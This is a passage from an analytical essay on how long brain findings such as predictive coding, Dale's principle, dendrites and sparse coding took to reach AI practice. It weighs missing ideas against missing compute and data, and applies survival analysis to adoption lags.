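A year later, *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) described a harder test, in which a ten-layer convolutional network was trained on full-size ImageNet photographs. The training method compared two settled states of the network, one with the output nudged slightly toward the correct answer and one with it nudged slightly away. The correct answer was missing from the network's top five guesses 13.2% of the time, against 12.2% for the same network trained with backpropagation. A variant that needs only one settled state, which is easier to imagine in a brain, had an error of 14.0%.

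Kerjan and colleagues believe they are the first to train a predictive coding network at this scale, though *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) mentions earlier recurrent versions with promising but less competitive results on ImageNet. The working date for rectification was based on recognizing objects in photographs. By that standard, predictive coding has worked since 2026 at the latest, 27 years after its model date.

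Predictive coding has no obvious advantage over backpropagation yet. The network needs several passes to settle on each example, and as the nudges shrink, the weight changes approach those of backpropagation. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), a thesis, notes that backpropagation cannot work on all layers in parallel, because each weight change depends on every later layer. A local rule could in principle avoid this. But Innocenti and colleagues left to future work whether their version saves computation or memory, and whether it can train transformers on large datasets. The leading language models with published training methods all use backpropagation.

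### Separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons

In 1935 the British physiologist Henry Dale suggested that a neuron releases the same chemical at all its endings. John Eccles and colleagues found evidence for this in the spinal cord in 1954. Modelers use "Dale's principle" to mean that a neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. Some neurons break this rule by releasing both excitatory and inhibitory transmitters, but it holds for most of the cortex, where roughly four in five neurons are excitatory.

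An artificial unit can have a weight of 3 to one unit and −1 to another, and training can change the sign of either. A cortical neuron that excites one cell can suppress another only by exciting an inhibitory neuron, which then suppresses the second cell.

Fukushima's 1980 neocognitron had separate excitatory and inhibitory cells and no negative weights. A 1989 network for reading zip codes dropped the separate inhibitory cells, because backpropagation adjusts positive and negative weights in the same way.

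Simply forcing every unit to keep one sign often makes training slower or less stable and the results worse, according to *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026). This is because the constraint can keep a weight from reaching its best value. For example, if that value is −0.1 and the unit may only excite, training can lower the weight only to zero. In 2021, Jonathan Cornford and colleagues got better results by adding a small group of inhibitory units that subtract from the excitatory units' input and also divide it. Their networks learned small image sets as well as ordinary networks did, but no more accurately.

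The 2026 paper also argues that the principle can help recurrent networks by steering them toward better solutions. *Dale's Principle is necessary for an optimal neuronal network's dynamics* (2013) had already proved that the networks with the best dynamics in one mathematical class obey the principle, but that result does not cover how well networks learn a task. Neither result concerns transformers, whose weights can be positive or negative.

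### Innate teaching signals

Most reinforcement learning programs receive one reward number, but animals seem to have many separate signals that guide learning in different parts of the brain. In 2014 Yoshinori Aso and colleagues mapped the neurons of the mushroom body, the fruit fly's center for learning by association, and identified about 20 types of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments. Songbirds have a signal for a single skill, singing. According to Marblestone's essay in Asterisk, dopamine neurons in a young bird signal whether a note came closer to its tutor's song or moved further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these corrections.

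Byrnes has built a theory of the whole brain around such signals. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume starts out useless and learns everything within a lifetime. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the innate circuits that guide this learning. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to one that makes them run. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of separate teaching signals, each paired with a learned circuit that predicts it. These predictors would let an instinct respond to situations it could not have evolved to recognize, such as embarrassing oneself in front of an admired scientist.

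Marblestone argues that AI has largely mastered network design and learning rules but has left training signals "deeply underexplored". To support Byrnes's division, he cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This would be expected if evolution had put most of its specific instructions there. But he acknowledges that the theory's details are far from validated.

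The closest experiments in machine learning add one general-purpose signal. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI gave a game-playing program a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are rare, the program averaged about 8,150 points with the bonus and about 2,500 without it. An additional teaching signal can make a large difference, but engineers did not copy this one from a brain circuit. Novelty bonuses go back to work on artificial curiosity in the early 1990s.

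Developers of large language models now combine several rewards, such as helpfulness ratings and automatic checks of mathematical answers and code. They reward behavior that they want and can measure. Nobody has tested a large set of reward signals modeled on the hypothalamus in a leading system, and neuroscientists don't understand the circuits well enough for developers to copy them.

### Why engineers left them out

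A biological detail may solve a problem that computers don't have. A graded voltage fades within a few millimeters of nerve fiber, whereas a spike arrives at full size over any distance. Many cells in the retina, whose signals travel less than a millimeter, do not spike. This suggests that spikes exist largely for transmission, and a chip can already transmit precise numbers without them. Dale's principle may also reflect the chemistry of a cell more than the needs of a computation. Researchers can test whether engineers lost anything by leaving out a detail by adding it to strong networks of several sizes and comparing them with unmodified versions given the same compute.

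The difficulty with spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) is that nobody knows what it achieves in a living brain. The classic experiments bathed the tissue in a higher concentration of calcium than the brain has. Yanis Inglebert and colleagues reported in 2020 that at natural levels, pairs of single spikes no longer strengthened the synapses they studied, though bursts of spikes did. An engineer can't tell whether a learning rule is good without knowing what it is meant to improve. Experiments that block STDP in live animals and record what the animals fail to learn would be more useful than another spiking network.

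Engineers already have simpler substitutes for dendrites and predictive coding. Adding layers to an ordinary network provides the same nonlinear steps as dendritic branches, and backpropagation directly computes the gradients that the best versions of predictive coding approximate. Fewer parameters or a similar error rate is not enough to make engineers switch, so a fair comparison would give both methods equal running time and tuning effort.

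Existing hardware may have favored the standard methods in these comparisons, an effect Sara Hooker has called the hardware lottery. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (2026) notes that decades of optimization have fitted backpropagation to existing processors, while predictive coding has to simulate its settling phase on them. Liu's energy figures show how the same mismatch affects spiking models. The decisive measurement is the total energy a finished chip uses to match the quality of an ordinary model. GPUs were not the obstacle if a spiking model still uses more energy than an ordinary one when it runs on a chip built for spikes.

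Finally, an idea may fail only because nobody has tried it on a large enough scale. *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that going from 0.4 to 1.0 billion weights raised accuracy on question answering from 28.4% to 29.0%. The experiments used at most half a billion tokens of training text, 1/360 of the amount used to train OPT, so they are weak evidence about large models. The trend across sizes is more informative than any single score. In *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), spiking conversions of four language models reproduced 88.3% of the original's characters for the smallest model but only 71.8% for the largest. The gap for predictive coding was negligible on small images and about one percentage point on full-size photographs. In both cases the brain-like method did relatively worse at the larger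 size, though better engineering could reverse both trends.

The strength of the evidence varies, and more than one explanation can apply to the same finding. For each finding, the table gives the explanation that current results best support.

| Finding | Likeliest reason | Result that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spikes | Serve biology | A finished spiking chip matches an ordinary model with less energy |
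| STDP | Function unknown | Animal experiments identify what the rule optimizes |
| Dendrites | Simpler substitute | Dendritic networks win at equal running time as both grow |
| Predictive coding | Simpler substitute | It learns something that backpropagation cannot, or costs less on its own hardware |
| Dale's principle | Serves biology | Sign limits improve large networks, not only small recurrent ones |
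| Innate teaching signals | Untested at scale | Large systems with many such signals do no better than those with a few |

### The effect on an average lag

Four of the findings described earlier became standard around 2012: the threshold unit after 98 years, rectification after 86, visual receptive fields after 50, and divisive normalization, briefly, after 30. The average is 66 years. These cases exclude findings that engineers have not adopted, so using them alone would overstate the share of findings that are adopted (all four) and the share that become standard within 50 years (half).

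Two of the unadopted findings are also more than 50 years old: Dale's principle, based on evidence from 1954 (72 years ago), and the line-length effect behind predictive coding (61 years ago). Including them lowers the share of findings that became standard within 50 years from two in four to two in six. Leaving out unadopted findings therefore makes adoption look faster and more likely than it was.

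Adding the waiting times to the average as if they were finished lags would also be a mistake, because each is only a minimum. The waiting time so far is only 12 years for innate teaching signals, counted from the fly study, 26 for dendritic spikes and 29 for STDP. Including these and the two older cases would lower the average to about 52 years, making adoption look faster because some findings have not been adopted. Statisticians have methods for unfinished cases of this kind.

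Deciding which findings belong on the list takes judgment. Neuroscientists have published many thousands of facts about the brain that no engineer has considered, and including them all would make the adoption rate close to zero. The decision also depends on why a finding hasn't been adopted. If spikes only serve to carry signals along nerve fibers, their absence from AI isn't a delay, and a forecaster can ignore them. If AGI requires innate teaching signals, the 12 years since 2014 are part of a delay that is still going on, and nobody knows how long it will last.

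## Were the delays caused by missing computers and data or by missing ideas?

Both caused delays, but at different times. In image recognition, missing ideas explain most of the delay up to 1989, and slow computers and small datasets explain most of it from then until 2012. The two causes are hard to separate completely because some ideas show little benefit until someone tries them in a large network.

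Researchers can test both explanations by mixing old and new methods and machines. If the delays came from a lack of computing power and data, an old method should work well on a modern machine with plenty of examples. If they came from a lack of ideas, the modern version of the method should run on an old machine.

### The zip-code network on a modern laptop

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran this kind of test in a 2022 blog post, *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*, by rebuilding the 1989 network that read handwritten zip codes. The original had trained for three days on a Sun workstation. His copy trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster, without using the laptop's graphics processor. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) adapts the post as a course exercise.

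The original digits seem to be lost, so Karpathy randomly picked the same number of images from MNIST, a larger standard collection, and shrank them to the old size. His copy misread 4.09% of the test digits, compared with 5.00% in the 1989 paper. The substitute digits may account for the difference, and he also had to guess some details of the design.

The faster machine did not make the old network much more accurate. Karpathy found that simply training it for longer on the same digits brought no substantial improvement. He then added later ideas one after another, keeping the size of the network and the 7,291 training digits the same:

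| Version | Test error |
| --- | --- |
| Copy of the 1989 network | 4.09% |
| With an error measure designed for choosing between categories | 4.38% |
| With a newer method of adjusting the weights | 3.59% |
| With training digits shifted by up to one pixel | 2.19% |
| With dropout and rectified units | 1.59% |

The new error measure made the test result slightly worse, but the network now got every training digit right. Its remaining problem was generalizing to new digits. Shifting the images helps with that, and so does dropout, which switches off some units at random during training so the others can't rely on them.

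Karpathy also tried more data:

| | 7,291 training digits | 50,000 training digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1989 methods | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| Later methods | 1.59% | 1.25% |

On this task, better ideas helped more than a sevenfold increase in data. They would also have been practical in 1989. The final recipe for the small dataset took almost four times as long to train as the original, so it would have needed almost 12 days on the 1989 workstation. Training on the larger dataset would have taken that workstation around three months, because Karpathy went through the 50,000 digits 100 times, about 30 times as many training steps as in 1989.

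The re-run shows that the 1989 group could have had a much better digit reader without a better computer, but not how easily they could have found it. Karpathy already knew which ideas had worked for other people, and he checked each change on the test digits, which makes the final figure a little optimistic. Fast computers also help researchers find good ideas. If the search took 50 trials, each as long as the final one, it would take about 600 days on the 1989 workstation and five hours on the laptop.

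Reading small gray digits is also easy by today's standards. Karpathy concluded that after these improvements he would have needed a larger network, and therefore a bigger computer, to make much more progress.

### Plain networks on graphics processors

A result from 2010 gives stronger support to the compute explanation. By then, most of the best digit-recognition systems used convolution, pre-training or a combination of several methods. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) tested whether these additions were necessary by training plain, fully connected networks with ordinary backpropagation and units with S-shaped activation functions.

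The best network Cireşan and colleagues trained had five hidden layers and 12.11 million weights. It misread 35 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, an error rate of 0.35%, compared with previous records of 0.39% and 0.40%. Training took 114.5 hours on a GPU, which ran the main calculations 40 times faster than a standard processor. Without the GPU, training would have taken about six months. They write that processors were at least 20 times slower in the late 1990s, when researchers first tested such networks on MNIST, so the same run would have taken about ten years at that time.

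They also relied on a newer idea, which was to rotate, stretch and warp all 60,000 training digits before each pass through the data, partly to imitate small tremors of the hand. The network therefore rarely trained on the same image twice, which kept it from memorizing the examples despite its millions of weights. Patrice Simard and colleagues had published the warping method in 2003 and used it to reach 0.40% error with a convolutional network.

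The plain network beat a seven-year-old convolutional one by only five digits in 10,000, a difference that could be chance. A lot of computing had replaced the wiring plan that engineers took from Hubel and Wiesel, with little gain in accuracy. Cireşan and colleagues concluded more boldly that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". A year later, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues lowered the error to 0.31% by combining several such networks.

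### From 1989 to 2012

The 2012 ImageNet network used the same basic design as the zip-code network and took only about twice as long to train, but nearly everything else about it was larger.

| | Zip-code network, 1989 | ImageNet network, 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | One Sun workstation | Two GTX 580 GPUs |
| Training time | 3 days | 5 to 6 days |
| Training images | 7,291 | About 1.2 million |
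| Numbers per image | 256 | 150,528 |
| Adjustable weights | 9,760 | 60 million |

By a rough calculation, training the 2012 ImageNet network at the speed of the 1989 workstation would have taken nearly 60,000 years. The 1989 zip-code network performed about 65,000 multiplications per digit and processed about 168,000 digits during training, counting repeats. The ImageNet network needed about 700 million multiplications per photograph and processed about 108 million photographs, so its training took about seven million times as much calculation.

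Later ideas would not have closed this gap. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019 engineers could match the 2012 network's accuracy with 1/44 of the training compute. Even with that saving, the old workstation would have needed more than 1,000 years. Hernandez and Brown think the figure of 44 may strongly understate the contribution of ideas, because it leaves out the progress that first made the task possible. But the prediction that an old machine would have been enough clearly fails for recognizing photographs with any method known today.

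The data were missing too. Earlier collections of labeled photographs mostly had tens of thousands of pictures. ImageNet's pictures came from the web, and its labels came from people paid through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Neither the web nor Mechanical Turk existed in 1989.

Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that GPU memory and training time were the main limits on the 2012 network's size, and they expected better results just from waiting for faster GPUs and larger datasets. They said they used convolution because a network needs built-in knowledge about images to make up for missing data. Dropout had a similar purpose. A later commentary in Communications of the ACM describes dropout as less crucial now and fears of overfitting (memorizing the training examples) as overblown. Some of the ideas of 2012 were partly substitutes for data.

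Hinton, who worked on both backpropagation in 1986 and the 2012 network, blamed missing ideas as much as missing computers and data. His 2015 lecture slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, list four reasons why backpropagation had disappointed people in 1986, two of each kind. Datasets were thousands of times too small and computers millions of times too slow, and researchers had also chosen poor starting weights and the wrong kind of unit. His estimate of computer speed agrees with the calculation above.

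But Hinton's diagnosis had changed over time. His undated talk *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings* blamed the shortage of labeled data and the difficulty of finding good weights, and recommended pre-training for both problems. According to the 2015 slides, training can succeed without pre-training. Inventors' explanations of a delay are useful evidence, but they tend to reflect whichever remedy has worked most recently.

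### Ideas that needed no new hardware

Several of the missing ideas would have run on the computers of the 1980s. The rectifier takes less calculation than the S-shaped functions it replaced, and Fukushima had used it in 1969. It also reduced the computing needed to train a network. Krizhevsky and colleagues said they could not have experimented with such large networks using S-shaped units. If the sixfold speedup they measured on a small network had held for the large one, S-shaped units would have extended its training from less than a week to about a month.

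Better starting weights didn't require more computing power or data either. Suppose every layer has 100 units, the inputs have a typical size of 1, and we draw the starting weights at random with a typical size of 0.01. Positive and negative terms partly cancel, so a sum of 100 of them has a typical size of √100 × 0.01, or 0.1. Each layer therefore makes the signal ten times smaller, and ten layers shrink it to one ten-billionth of its original size. Weights with a typical size of 0.1 would have preserved the signal's size. The error signals that backpropagation sends backward through the layers shrink or grow for the same reason.

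Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio published an influential analysis of this problem in 2010, though the arithmetic would have been just as easy in 1980. LeCun's group was already adjusting the starting weights to the number of inputs in 1989, so part of the solution was known.

Researchers could also have combined a neocognitron-like network with backpropagation sooner, since both existed by 1980. A VAX-11/780, a common laboratory computer of the time, ran at roughly a tenth of the speed of the 1989 workstation, so training the zip-code network on it would have taken about a month, which is slow but feasible. A group in 1980 would still have needed several thousand labeled digits, but could have collected them by hand.

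### The fifty-year delay in vision

The 50 years from Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy of cells to the wide use of convolutional networks fall into three stages, and the evidence suggests that the delay in the last stage had a different cause from the earlier delays.

| Stage | Years | Main shortage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding to model, 1962 to 1980 | 18 | Ideas |
| Model to working system, 1980 to 1989 | 9 | Ideas |
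| Working system to wide use, 1989 to 2012 | 23 | Compute and data |

Part of the delay came from waiting for more biological findings, since the recordings behind the neocognitron's upper layers date from the 1970s. Writing down a model does not require a fast computer, and Fukushima was able to build the neocognitron even though a shortage of computer memory limited it.

Between 1980 and 1989, the main obstacle was the lack of an effective learning rule, and a working digit reader followed within three years of the 1986 backpropagation papers. From 1989 to 2012, the network design changed little while the amount of computation grew by a factor of seven million. Rectified units and dropout helped toward the end of this period, so new ideas also contributed.

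By this count, missing ideas explain 27 of the 50 years, and missing computers and data explain the other 23. The exact split depends on the dates chosen, but neither explanation covers the whole period.

Vision may have been unusually slow because photographs are large and people have to label them. Tesauro's backgammon program used temporal-difference learning only four years after Sutton published the theory in 1988. A program that plays against itself produces its own training data, and a backgammon position takes far fewer numbers to describe than a photograph. If missing computers and data caused the delays, we would expect a short delay for such a task.

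### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws a general rule from this kind of history, arguing that methods that can use more computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. Sutton reasons that available computing power hardly changes during a research project of a year or two, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. Over a longer period, computation becomes much cheaper. The built-in knowledge then stops helping, or gets in the way, and a simpler, more general method based on search or learning overtakes it.

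He gives examples from four fields. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, learned features replaced edge detectors and other hand-designed features.

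Sutton's vision example also weakens his argument. He writes that modern networks keep "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", but convolution is knowledge about images that a designer builds in, and it was still helping the best vision programs 30 years after 1989. Transformers have since dropped much of it, which fits the lesson, but they needed hundreds of millions of images to do without it.

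A more basic objection is that using more computation also takes ideas. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that anyone can try making a small model bigger, so if that reliably worked, the field would have discovered the benefits of scale at once. Large networks can fail to train in many ways, and avoiding these failures took careful engineering. In a small example from 2010, a network that Cireşan and colleagues trained with nine hidden layers of 1,000 units made more errors than a network with four hidden layers and fewer weights.

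The lesson also applies less to neuroscience than it may seem to. Sutton objects to building in the contents of minds, such as human ideas about space or objects, and wants engineers to build in only methods for discovering such things. A learning rule copied from the brain would be such a method, so his argument gives little reason not to copy one.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, agrees that computers determined which ideas succeeded but emphasizes the type of computer. She argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost for a long time, although most of their components were in place by 1989.

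Hooker blames the standard processor for the delay. A neural network spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers, and these multiplications can happen in any order. A standard processor works through instructions largely one after another and fetches the numbers from memory through a narrow channel. A GPU does many simple calculations at once because its makers designed it to draw images in video games. Hooker compares a 2012 Google project, which used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognize cats, with a project a year later that did the same job with two cores and four GPUs.

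Software also contributed to the delays. AI researchers mostly used LISP and Prolog, languages that suit logical rules. Cireşan and colleagues recall that before 2007, GPU programmers had to write every calculation as a graphics operation. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, says the history of neural networks is inseparable from hardware and notes that the weights of Rosenblatt's early perceptron were electrical components turned by motors.

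One objection is that researchers can influence which machines exist. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for hardware still in development, which would help create a market for it. Hooker describes such attempts around 1990, including an analog neural-network chip, but they had too few customers to fund new versions and did not last. Designing a chip now costs tens of millions of dollars and takes two or three years, so mostly large companies can do it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds that the hardware lottery can speed up research, as it did once deep networks began to run on GPUs.

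A bigger problem is that well-suited hardware might have shortened the 23-year stage substantially, but by less than half. Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, but the 2010 digit experiment allows a rough estimate. A GPU then sped up the calculation about 40 times, and Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power for a given price grew 100 to 1,000 times per decade. At those rates, a 40-fold gain takes five to eight years, so well-suited hardware might have brought the 2012 result forward by that much. Standard processors improved more slowly after about 2005, so waiting for them to catch up with GPUs could have taken longer, but the amount of calculation required still mattered more than the type of machine.

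### Ideas that pay off only at large scale

The rectifier needed no new hardware, but a researcher in 1989 would have had little reason to adopt it. When Karpathy replaced the S-shaped units in the zip-code network with rectified ones and changed nothing else, he saw no substantial gain. He also built a tiny vision transformer with about as many weights as the original convolutional network, and it did worse. A researcher who had invented the rectifier or the transformer in 1989 and tested it fairly might have abandoned it.

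Language models provide the best measurements of this effect. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of this gain by removing improvements from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer itself, made training less than ten times more efficient at small scale.

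They found most of the missing gain by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one step at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. They express this advantage as a multiplier f(C), meaning that the new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match what the old method achieves with C.

As compute increases, the multiplier grows if the new method's error falls faster than the old method's. In a made-up example, the old method's avoidable error is C⁻⁰·⁰⁵ and the new method's is C⁻⁰·⁰⁶, where C is compute in multiples of the smallest experiment.

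| Avoidable error | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 0.50 | 1 million | 100,000 | 10 times |
| 0.25 | 1 trillion | 10 billion | 100 times |

The new method looks useless in the smallest experiment. The method is the same in every row, so the whole saving comes from running it with more compute.

In experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 8 times at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a better one. Extrapolating the trend to 2023 training budgets gives an advantage of 352 times for an early transformer. A better balance between model size and the amount of text, which also matters more at large scale, contributes another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain of about 3,360 times that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. Improvements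 made to transformers after 2017 gave about the same modest benefit at every size tested.

The figure of 352 is uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, far fewer than the models of 2023, and more careful tuning might have improved the LSTMs and narrowed the gap. Ho and colleagues had also fitted formulas to published results to look for improvements that grow with scale, and found that these had a negligible effect. Direct experiments are better evidence here than a fit to models that differed in many ways at once, but nobody has repeated the comparison at full size.

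If the pattern holds, a shortage of compute can be mistaken for a lack of ideas. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods may do worse than existing ones in small tests but better in large ones, so limits on compute would keep researchers from discovering them. The same could be true of some findings about the brain that engineers have tried only in small networks.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the pattern: researchers may have developed methods that suit large scales because they expected more compute every year. If so, methods that make much better use of small computers may also exist, and few people have looked for them.

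## Has the delay been getting shorter?

The delay may have been getting shorter, but there are too few cases to tell. Engineers found practical uses for some brain findings published since 1995 within 4 to 13 years, compared with 27 to 83 years for older ones. But a finding from 2010 has not had time to show a long delay, so recent delays would look short even if nothing had changed. None of the recent findings has become standard in leading systems.

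### The earlier cases

| Idea | Finding | Model | Working | Wide use | Direction of influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold unit | 1914 | 1943 | 1989 | 2012 | Brain to AI |
| Learning by changing synapses | 1973 | 1958 | 1989 | 2012 | Psychology to AI |
| Backpropagation | None | 1970 | 1989 | 2012 | Mathematics to AI |
| Visual receptive fields | 1962 | 1980 | 1989 | 2012 | Brain to AI |
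| Rectification | 1926 | 1941 | 2009 | 2012 | Brain to AI, weakly |
| Divisive normalization | 1982 | 1992 | 2009 | 2012 to 2015 | Brain to AI |
| Reward prediction error | 1990 | 1988 | 1992 | 2015 | AI to brain |
| Experience replay | 1994 | 1991 | 2013 | 2015 | Mostly within AI |
| Predictive coding | 1965 | 1999 | 2026 | Not yet | Brain to AI |

The two 2015 dates are judgments, based on when DeepMind's Atari program, which used both methods, appeared in *Nature*. Many other groups then built on it.

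Five of these ideas began with a measurement of the nervous system that later influenced engineers: the threshold unit, receptive fields, rectification, divisive normalization and predictive coding. The delay between the finding and the working date ranged from 27 to 83 years. Theories have recently moved from AI to neuroscience in as little as three years.

Four of the five findings became standard, and all four reached wide use in 2012, when a single network won the ImageNet competition. Their lags fall steadily, from 98 years for the 1914 finding to 30 years for the 1982 finding, but lags that end in the same year must be shorter for later findings. The four lags are therefore closer to one observation than to four, and are weak evidence that the delay has been getting shorter.

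### Four later cases

In 2005 Torkel Hafting, May-Britt Moser, Edvard Moser and colleagues in Norway reported grid cells, cells in the rat brain that each fire when the rat is at any point of a triangular grid across the floor. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to track position from speed and turns, and some of its units developed similar grids. A program that used this network found goals in virtual mazes better than programs without it, and it took shortcuts when new routes opened. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2022 that such grids appear only if the designers make particular choices about what the network must output. No leading system is publicly known to use the method.

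**Lasting changes at synapses.** In 2009 Guang Yang and colleagues reported that learning in mice leaves changes in dendritic spines, the tiny outgrowths that carry most excitatory synapses, and that some of these changes last for months. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind cited this and similar experiments up to 2015 in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), which introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC). EWC lets a network learn a new task while protecting the weights that mattered for an old one. It minimizes

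error on the new task + (λ/2) × [F₁(w₁ − w₁\*)² + F₂(w₂ − w₂\*)² + …]

Here w₁\* is the value of the first weight after training on the old task, F₁ measures how much the weight mattered for that task, and λ sets the overall strength of the protection. Hassabis and colleagues compare each term to a spring that pulls a weight back toward its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights.

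EWC keeps the unit from forgetting robins when it learns about penguins. After the unit learned that robins fly, its weights were 1 and 0. Only the first input was active for robins, so F is positive for the first weight and zero for the second. With EWC, training on penguins ends with weights of 1 and −1, and the unit gets both birds right without further training on robins.

EWC allowed one network to learn ten Atari games in turn, though not as well as ten separate networks would. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), with the same title as the original paper, confirmed on altered images of handwritten digits that EWC greatly reduces forgetting while slightly impairing new learning. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) describes EWC as promising but identifies several unresolved questions about its wider use and theory. Published training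 methods for leading language models do not rely on it. Part of the idea predates the 2009 finding, since in 2005 Stefano Fusi and colleagues had modeled synapses that become harder to change.

A fruit fly spreads about 50 types of smell signal over some 2,000 cells. In 2013 Sophie Caron and colleagues found that each cell receives an apparently random handful of these signals. Inhibition then silences all but the most active 5% or so, and those cells serve as a tag for the odor. In 2017 Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha turned this circuit into a hashing algorithm. It gives similar items similar tags, so a computer can find near matches without comparing everything. On standard collections of images and word data, it found near matches more accurately than a conventional method of the same kind, especially with short tags. Researchers have extended the algorithm, but most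 large search systems use other methods, such as networks of links between neighboring items.

**Sparse coding.** Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed in 1996 that the visual cortex describes each scene with a few elements from a large dictionary:

image ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, with most of the a's equal to zero

They trained a program to find a dictionary of this kind for photographs of nature, and the dictionary's elements resembled the receptive fields that Hubel and Wiesel had measured in simple cells. By 2006 engineers were using learned dictionaries to remove noise from photographs. Since 2023, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have applied the same idea to the activity inside language models, where a single unit often responds to several unrelated things but a dictionary element may respond to just one, such as Arabic text. This is the only one of the four ideas with substantial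 current use, though it is used to study language models and is not part of how they work. Its value is disputed. In 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave the method lower priority after a simpler technique did better at detecting harmful requests.

| Idea | Finding | Model | Working | In use now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid cells | 2005 | 2006 | 2018 | Research only |
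| Lasting synaptic changes | 2009 | 2005 | 2016 | Research only |
| Fly smell circuit | 2013 | 2017 | 2017 | Little outside research |
| Sparse coding | 1959 | 1996 | 2006 | Interpreting language models |

The working dates are generous. They count virtual mazes, video games and standard test collections as practical tasks.

### Why the raw trend misleads

The three most recent findings in this table took 13, 7 and 4 years to reach a working date, an average of 8 years, compared with about 55 years for the five older lags. The recent average understates the delay because it leaves out every recent finding that will take longer.

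Suppose that true lags are spread evenly between 0 and 40 years and have never changed. Someone who collects finished cases in 2026 would find:

| Year of finding | Years since then | Share finished | Average finished lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 66 | 100% | 20 years |
| 1990 | 36 | 90% | 18 years |
| 2010 | 16 | 40% | 8 years |
| 2020 | 6 | 15% | 3 years |

A finding from 2010 can have reached machine learning by now only if it took 16 years or less, and the findings that have done so took 8 years on average. The other 60% of findings from 2010 are still on their way, so the average leaves them out. As a result, the lag seems to fall from 20 years to 8, even though findings move into machine learning at the same speed throughout.

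If lags are evenly spread and some are longer than the time available so far, the lags of findings that have already reached machine learning will average half that time. The findings of 2005, 2009 and 2013 have had 21, 17 and 13 years, so their expected average lag is 8.5 years, close to the actual average of 8. These three short lags are therefore not evidence that the delay is getting shorter. To tell whether it is, we would need to know how many other findings from those years have not yet reached machine learning.

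### What survival analysis can and cannot correct

Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods that doctors use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. These methods count a finding that has not reached machine learning after 12 years as unadopted for those 12 years, then drop it from the calculation without counting it as a success or a failure.

The cases with a usable finding date, including those that engineers have not adopted, fall into two groups:

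| Findings | Years to working date | Still waiting after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1985 | 27, 27, 47, 61, 75, 83 | 72 years |
| Since 1995 | 4, 7, 13 | 12, 26 and 29 years |

Sparse coding took 47 years to reach machine learning. Dale's principle, an older finding, has not yet reached it, and neither have three recent ones: innate teaching signals, dendritic spikes and spike timing.

The most common method, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, works through the recent group as follows:

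1. At 4 years, one of six findings reaches its working date, so 5/6, or 83%, are still waiting.
2. At 7 years, one of the remaining five does, which leaves 4/5 of 83%, or 67%.
3. At 12 years, innate teaching signals drop out of the count because nobody knows what will happen to them next.
4. At 13 years, one of the remaining three reaches its working date, which leaves 2/3 of 67%, or 44%.

By this estimate, half the recent findings reach a working date within 13 years, compared with 61 years for the older group. Even after the correction, the delay appears to have shortened, but there is very little evidence for this.

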